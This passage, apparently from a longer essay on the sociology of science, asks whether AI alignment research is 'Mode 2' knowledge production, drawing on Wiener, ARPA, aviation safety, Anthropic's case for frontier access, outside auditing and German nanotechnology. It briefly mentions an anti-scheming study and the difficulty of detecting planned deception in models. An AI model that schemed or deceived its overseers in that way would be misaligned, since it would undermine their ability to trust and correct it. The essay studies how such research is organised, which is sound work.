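| Heterogeneity of sites | Present | Yes: a company and a non-profit formed a team for the project | Partly: a non-profit outside the universities, but a single employer |
| Reflexivity and social accountability | Much reflection, but little say for the people affected | Much reflection, and no sign that the public helped to set the question | Some reflection, and no sign of outside influence |
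| Quality control | New channels, but mostly judges from the same community | Mixed: a preprint, with an outside tester among the authors | Narrow: mathematicians can check the proofs, and a shorter version went through peer review |

Both projects took place at least partly outside universities, so sorting research by employer would put both in Mode 2. Yet *Logical Induction* is closer to the Mode 1 ideal than most university research is. It addresses a problem chosen because it seemed fundamental, proves theorems about it and leaves the applications for later. A rich donor can pay for this kind of work as easily as a university can, and with fewer demands for useful results than many professors now face. The anti-scheming study had a practical aim, but it was a collaboration between two organisations largely within one field.

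## Which criticisms still apply when alignment is called Mode 2?

Hessels and van Lente objected that the five attributes need not go together, and these mixed scores show that in alignment research they often do not. Anyone who calls the whole field Mode 2 because it has all five is therefore mistaken. The objection does not rule out a weaker description, that much alignment research starts from systems in use and takes place at linked organisations outside the university, whatever else it lacks. This description is worth testing against the remaining criticisms because funders and companies could still base decisions on it.

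### Older warnings and older safety research

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener described the central problem of alignment long before the field existed. He warned that people who cannot interrupt a fast machine had "better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they want. He imagined the owner of an automatic bottle factory who sets it to maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. Wiener also saw why testing would be hard. Nobody could train a machine to run a push-button war on real experience, because enough of it would probably wipe out humanity. Its developers would have to use a war game, and if its rules for winning differed from what their country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. Alignment researchers who test models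 in invented situations face the same difficulty.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* connects Wiener's essay with today's AI safety community. But the essay shows only that the worry is old. Wiener adapted it from a lecture and did not propose a research programme.

Norbert Wiener's wartime work is a closer precedent for how alignment researchers are organised. In the early 1940s the American government paid him to work out how to predict the paths of enemy aircraft so that anti-aircraft guns could hit them. With the engineer Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, he came to see both guns and nervous systems as feedback systems, which use the results of their actions to correct them. Nobody could divide the resulting theory into an engineering part and a physiological part, so it meets the 1994 book's strict definition of transdisciplinarity better than most alignment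 research does.

In the 1960s the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, paid for AI laboratories at universities such as MIT and Stanford and let their directors choose most of the problems. In 1969 Congress restricted the department to research with a direct military purpose. In 1971 ARPA began a programme that paid a university, companies and a non-profit to work towards a fixed target, a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. So within ten years the same patron moved from supporting something close to Mode 1 to supporting something closer to Mode 2 in the same field.

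Safety engineering is the best match. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety partly to this tradition, which studies accidents in systems such as power stations and aircraft. In 1978 a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear fault. The following year NASA brought psychologists and airlines together to study how crews share information, and United began training its crews accordingly in 1981. NASA was already collecting confidential reports of dangerous incidents from pilots and air traffic controllers. The problem came from people who flew aircraft, several professions worked on it, and airlines and regulators judged the results by whether flying became safer. This work fits the Mode 2 label at least as well as the anti-scheming study does.

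Unlike aviation researchers, who had a long record of crashes to learn from, alignment researchers who worry about future systems cannot check their methods against the disasters they hope to prevent. This difficulty is new, or at least unusual, but it concerns the evidence and not how people organise the research.

The objection that Mode 2 is not new defeats any claim that alignment researchers invented this way of working, but not the weaker claim that their field is organised this way.

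### What the label adds to "applied safety research"

If the way of working is old, a plainer name might do just as well. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a simple definition that counts a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. That definition covers research on biased algorithms and misinformation, although many people in the field treat such work as marginal to AI safety or separate from it.

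Defining alignment research by its aim leaves open who does it and who judges it. The Mode 2 label is supposed to fill this gap. It leads a newcomer to expect that several disciplines share a framework and that people outside science help judge the quality of the work. For most alignment research, there is little evidence of the shared framework and less of the outside judgment, so the label misleads on both points, though it is accurate about where the researchers work.

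"Applied safety research" is misleading in a different way, because it suggests that a finished science already exists to be applied. Mode 2's proponents originally objected to the word "applied" for this reason. The label also excludes *Logical Induction*. A description such as "safety research done largely at AI companies and non-profits, and judged mostly by people in the same community" is more accurate than either label.

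The five attributes are more useful as a list of questions than as a label, because someone who has already classified the field as Mode 2 might not think to ask about each one. *Studying People to Study AI* reports that critics accused the AI safety community of excluding outside voices, and that researchers responded by taking up broader subjects such as technical governance and the safety of whole systems. Asking about each attribute separately could show whether this response gave new people a part in decisions or only added topics to the research.

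### Does Weingart's diagnosis fit better?

Weingart argued instead that politics had come to depend on certain fields and then drew them into its conflicts. Some of the recent history of alignment looks like this. Ahmed and colleagues write in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that public discussion of AI as an existential threat led policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic to turn to the AI safety community for solutions. Researchers also moved into government. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, became head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI, according to Transformer.

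Political conflict followed. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American government renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments were announcing what they thought the research was for, though the researchers' daily work need not have changed. As with the German physicists who warned about the climate in 1986, experts had warned politicians of a danger, and the politicians then began to decide which parts of it mattered.

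The funding fits less well. German climate researchers gained public funds after their warning, whereas private donors were paying for alignment research before governments took much interest. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt that year. Ahmed and colleagues found that the community survived the loss. Transformer reports that American federal agencies still have limited interest in alignment research. Weingart's later work covers commercial research as well as policy, but neither politics nor profit explains donors who fund research because of a moral argument about the distant future.

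Political demand also does not easily explain company research. In the sample used in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as medical and financial uses, persuasion, misinformation or copyright. Several of these topics had already led to lawsuits. If public controversy determined research topics, one would expect more papers about them.

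These figures also fit the Mode 2 description poorly. A context of application should include what happens when patients or investors use the product, and published research mostly stops before that point. Companies do monitor how people use their systems, but they don't publish the records, so publications understate how much companies know. Even so, the figures show that the "context of application" is often development within the company, involving few of the product's users.

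Weingart's diagnosis explains the government testing institutes and the demand for expert advice better than the Mode 2 thesis does, though the thesis better describes the joint projects of companies and non-profits. The generality objection therefore limits the Mode 2 description to part of the field and rules out using alignment as evidence about science as a whole.

### Must alignment researchers work at AI companies?

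Someone could use even the narrower description to argue that alignment research belongs in AI companies. If useful knowledge about AI systems can arise only where people build and use them, outsiders will always be behind. AI companies already make this argument, though without the Mode 2 vocabulary.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says it exists largely because it believes that safety researchers need "frontier" models, the most capable ones available. It argues that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow, to guess whether it will work on the next one. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them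 are likely to produce convincing evidence of it. *The Checklist*, a plan for Anthropic's safety work, similarly treats failing to find enough computing power as a threat to safety research.

Anthropic benefits from this argument because it gives the company a reason to build systems that it considers potentially catastrophic, and it may reassure researchers who would otherwise hesitate to work there. Transformer accuses the leaders of AI companies in general of warning about disaster and then presenting themselves as the people who must build the technology first. Anthropic admits that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous systems, and calls the choice a difficult trade-off. The company's interest in the argument is a reason to check it, just as the interest of Mode 2's proponents was a reason to check theirs, and checking it gives a mixed result.

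The claim that outsiders are at a disadvantage is correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. Outsiders cannot afford to repeat the training to check a company's decisions. Companies also have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public.

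But a researcher can have access to a model without working for its developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes what thorough outside assessors would need, including versions of a model without its safety restrictions, permission to retrain it, and information about how the company trained it. At present the developer decides whether to allow this. Many outsiders can only send questions to a model and read its answers, and they seldom get access more than a few weeks before its release. British and American government testers, METR, and Apollo Research have had deeper access, so companies are able to grant it. If a company let a university team retrain its best models for a year, the team would have most of what Anthropic's scientific reasons require. Anthropic's remaining reason is the practical one that a safety method has to get into real products quickly, which is easier for employees.

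Working for a company does not guarantee access to the best models either. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on them. But access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. Staff also need company approval to publish papers. A former OpenAI employee said that people avoid projects they expect the company to block, and that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. If this is typical, companies are the best equipped to study AI's dangers but also have some of the strongest reasons not to publish what they find.

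Another reply is that researchers can learn enough from smaller models. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose that governments require large companies to release small "analog" models, trained similarly to their largest ones and partly from them. They say recent research shows that safety methods developed on such models also work on the largest systems. They too have an interest, since they work at Martian, an AI company that could study the released models. Under their proposal, outsiders would still depend on the large companies for models, but the companies would be legally required to provide them instead of doing so voluntarily.

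Small models are probably enough for some questions and useless for others. Researchers can't test a method for detecting planned deceptions on a model too weak to plan one. But what counts as small keeps changing. Anyone can now download models that outperform the leading ones of early 2023, when Anthropic wrote its argument, so outsiders can do some of the experiments that once required a job at a large company. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that universities may be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model.

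Researchers who prefer theory have a deeper objection, which is that good results on today's best model may tell us little about whether alignment is easy or practically impossible. Anthropic's own *Core views* partly supports them, warning that the impossible case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems exist. A proof about all systems of a certain kind might help more, if anyone could find one that applied to real systems. Anthropic replies that people who reason without experiments may spend years on problems that never arise and miss the ones that do. Both risks are real, so a sensible funder would pay for some of each kind of work.

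The criticism that the Mode 2 thesis is advocacy defeats the argument that alignment researchers ought to work in companies. Their research needs better access to models, but employment is only one way to get it. The criticism does not refute the claim that alignment researchers largely do work in companies, which can be true no matter who benefits from saying so.

### The case for calling the field immature

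People outside the companies also have a convenient description of the field. Many alignment researchers call it "pre-paradigmatic", Thomas Kuhn's term for a field whose researchers do not yet share basic concepts and methods. This could well be true, but it also suggests that funders should support many independent projects, train newcomers and not expect results soon, which suits small non-profits, training programmes and academics without access to the best models.

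*Towards Integrated Alignment* shows how easily a diagnosis of a field can become a request for resources. It describes alignment as being at "an inflection point" and calls for a common vocabulary, shared datasets, open models and investment in platforms that would give alignment specialists computing power. These requests are reasonable, and outsiders could use the shared data to check companies' claims. But anyone who wanted the money for another reason would have the same motive to say that the field had reached a turning point. *Real-World Gaps*, written by outside researchers, likewise recommends that companies give outside researchers more data.

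A field's immaturity is also a good excuse for a lack of results. If an alignment project produces nothing after five years, its supporters can say that the foundations were not ready, and nobody can easily prove them wrong. A company can similarly say that the important dangers will appear only in its next model. In both cases it would help to ask in advance what result would count as failure.

A funder who thinks alignment research is pre-paradigmatic expects it to become a normal discipline and will pay for work on basic concepts, while one who thinks it is Mode 2 sees no reason why it should ever become one and will pay for joint projects with the people who build and use AI. Chemical engineering and computer science settled into disciplines, so the field's present disorder is weak evidence for either view.

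### German nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the molecular scale, went through a similar debate twenty years ago. Governments expected it to transform manufacturing and medicine, and researchers came to it from physics, chemistry, biomedicine and engineering. Nobody could find a satisfactory technical definition, so *Mode 2 and its discontents* suggested defining it as "the application of mode 2 values to the physical sciences".

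In *Effects of 'Mode 2'-Related Policy on the Research Process* (2007), Wald tested whether publicly funded nanotechnology in Germany was Mode 2. He took a random sample of 25 from 223 research groups, replaced five that refused, and interviewed the head of each group. Fundamental research made up more than 60 per cent of the work in 14 groups, and applied research made up more than half in only two. The average group contained 2.1 disciplines. Only 11 groups worked with companies, although 22 considered collaboration essential. Wald concluded that a supposed model case of Mode 2 was mostly Mode 1.

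The funding rules nevertheless affected the research. The German research ministry and the European Union often required an industrial partner or a practical use, and outside money paid for an average of 71 per cent of the groups' research. Nine group heads said that incentives from outside their organisation had influenced their choice of topic, and five said the same about their choice of partners. All 11 groups with industrial partners reported bad experiences. Some complained that companies used university laboratories as cheap labour, and one said that groups had to find an industrial partner "whether it fits or not".

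Wald's sample was small, and he notes that researchers may exaggerate outside interference when talking to another researcher. German research institutes were also unusually separate from one another, which may have prevented Mode 2 from developing there. He could not tell whether the Mode 2 thesis had shaped the policy or had been drawn from existing policies. But the study shows that a description of a field can be wrong even while rules that match it change what its researchers do.

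The nanotechnology case shows the value of looking inside research groups. Policymakers called the field integrated, while some analysts thought it was a loose collection of ordinary physics and chemistry. To address the dispute, Porter and Youtie (2009) mapped the subjects of nanotechnology papers and of the works they cited. Nobody seems to have published a similar map for alignment. Such a map could show whether papers that mention human values cite much philosophy or psychology, or mostly other machine learning papers.

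### How a funder could make the description true

A large donor who believed that alignment was Mode 2 could confirm the belief through its own funding rules, as a research council does when it requires partners and then counts them. If the donor favoured projects with a company partner, at least three disciplines and a panel of outside users, applicants would find partners, invite a philosopher or a lawyer to join, and hold two panel meetings a year.

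Some attributes are easier to produce in this way than others. A company's name on a paper is easy to get if the company wants free research. A shared theory that can't be separated into law and computer science takes years to develop, and funders can't guarantee one by asking for it in applications. The German groups remained close to single disciplines even though their funders wanted them to mix. So money would probably change where research is done first and transdisciplinarity last, and an evaluator who relied on institutional addresses would be the most easily fooled.

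A donor's belief could spread further in alignment than a ministry's did in nanotechnology, because so much of the money outside the companies comes from a small circle. The field-building study by Ahmed and colleagues describes a community that runs forums, offers career advice, makes forecasts about AI and holds prize competitions. In their account, a typical recruit joins a student group, reads the group's books, takes a job at an AI company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the forums. A funder who pays for the student group and the prize can influence which problems seem important before the recruit has written a grant application.

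Research topics may already follow money. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer also quotes two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who explained the fashion among their colleagues by saying "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." This evidence is only opinions and a joke, and interpretability may have attracted people because it is interesting. Navaie draws on the field-building study to make a related warning that everyone in a close community that relies on trust and reputation may end up sharing the same assumptions. He hopes that his code of outside checks would reduce this danger.

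As far as is known, no funder has adopted the Mode 2 label for alignment, so the label cannot have produced the field's current attributes. The self-fulfilment objection therefore does not apply to the present description, but it would weaken future evidence for that description if funders adopted the label. An evaluator could then check whether partnerships outlast the grants that required them.

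The belief that serious alignment work happens only at companies may be self-fulfilling. If talented students believe it, they leave universities, which then have fewer people who can supervise the work or argue for access to models. Companies gain staff and publish more of the important papers, which makes the belief more accurate for the next group of students. High salaries and expensive computers would draw people to companies in any case, so it is hard to say how much the belief contributes. One could get some idea by giving university teams the same access to models as company staff and seeing how many researchers still left.
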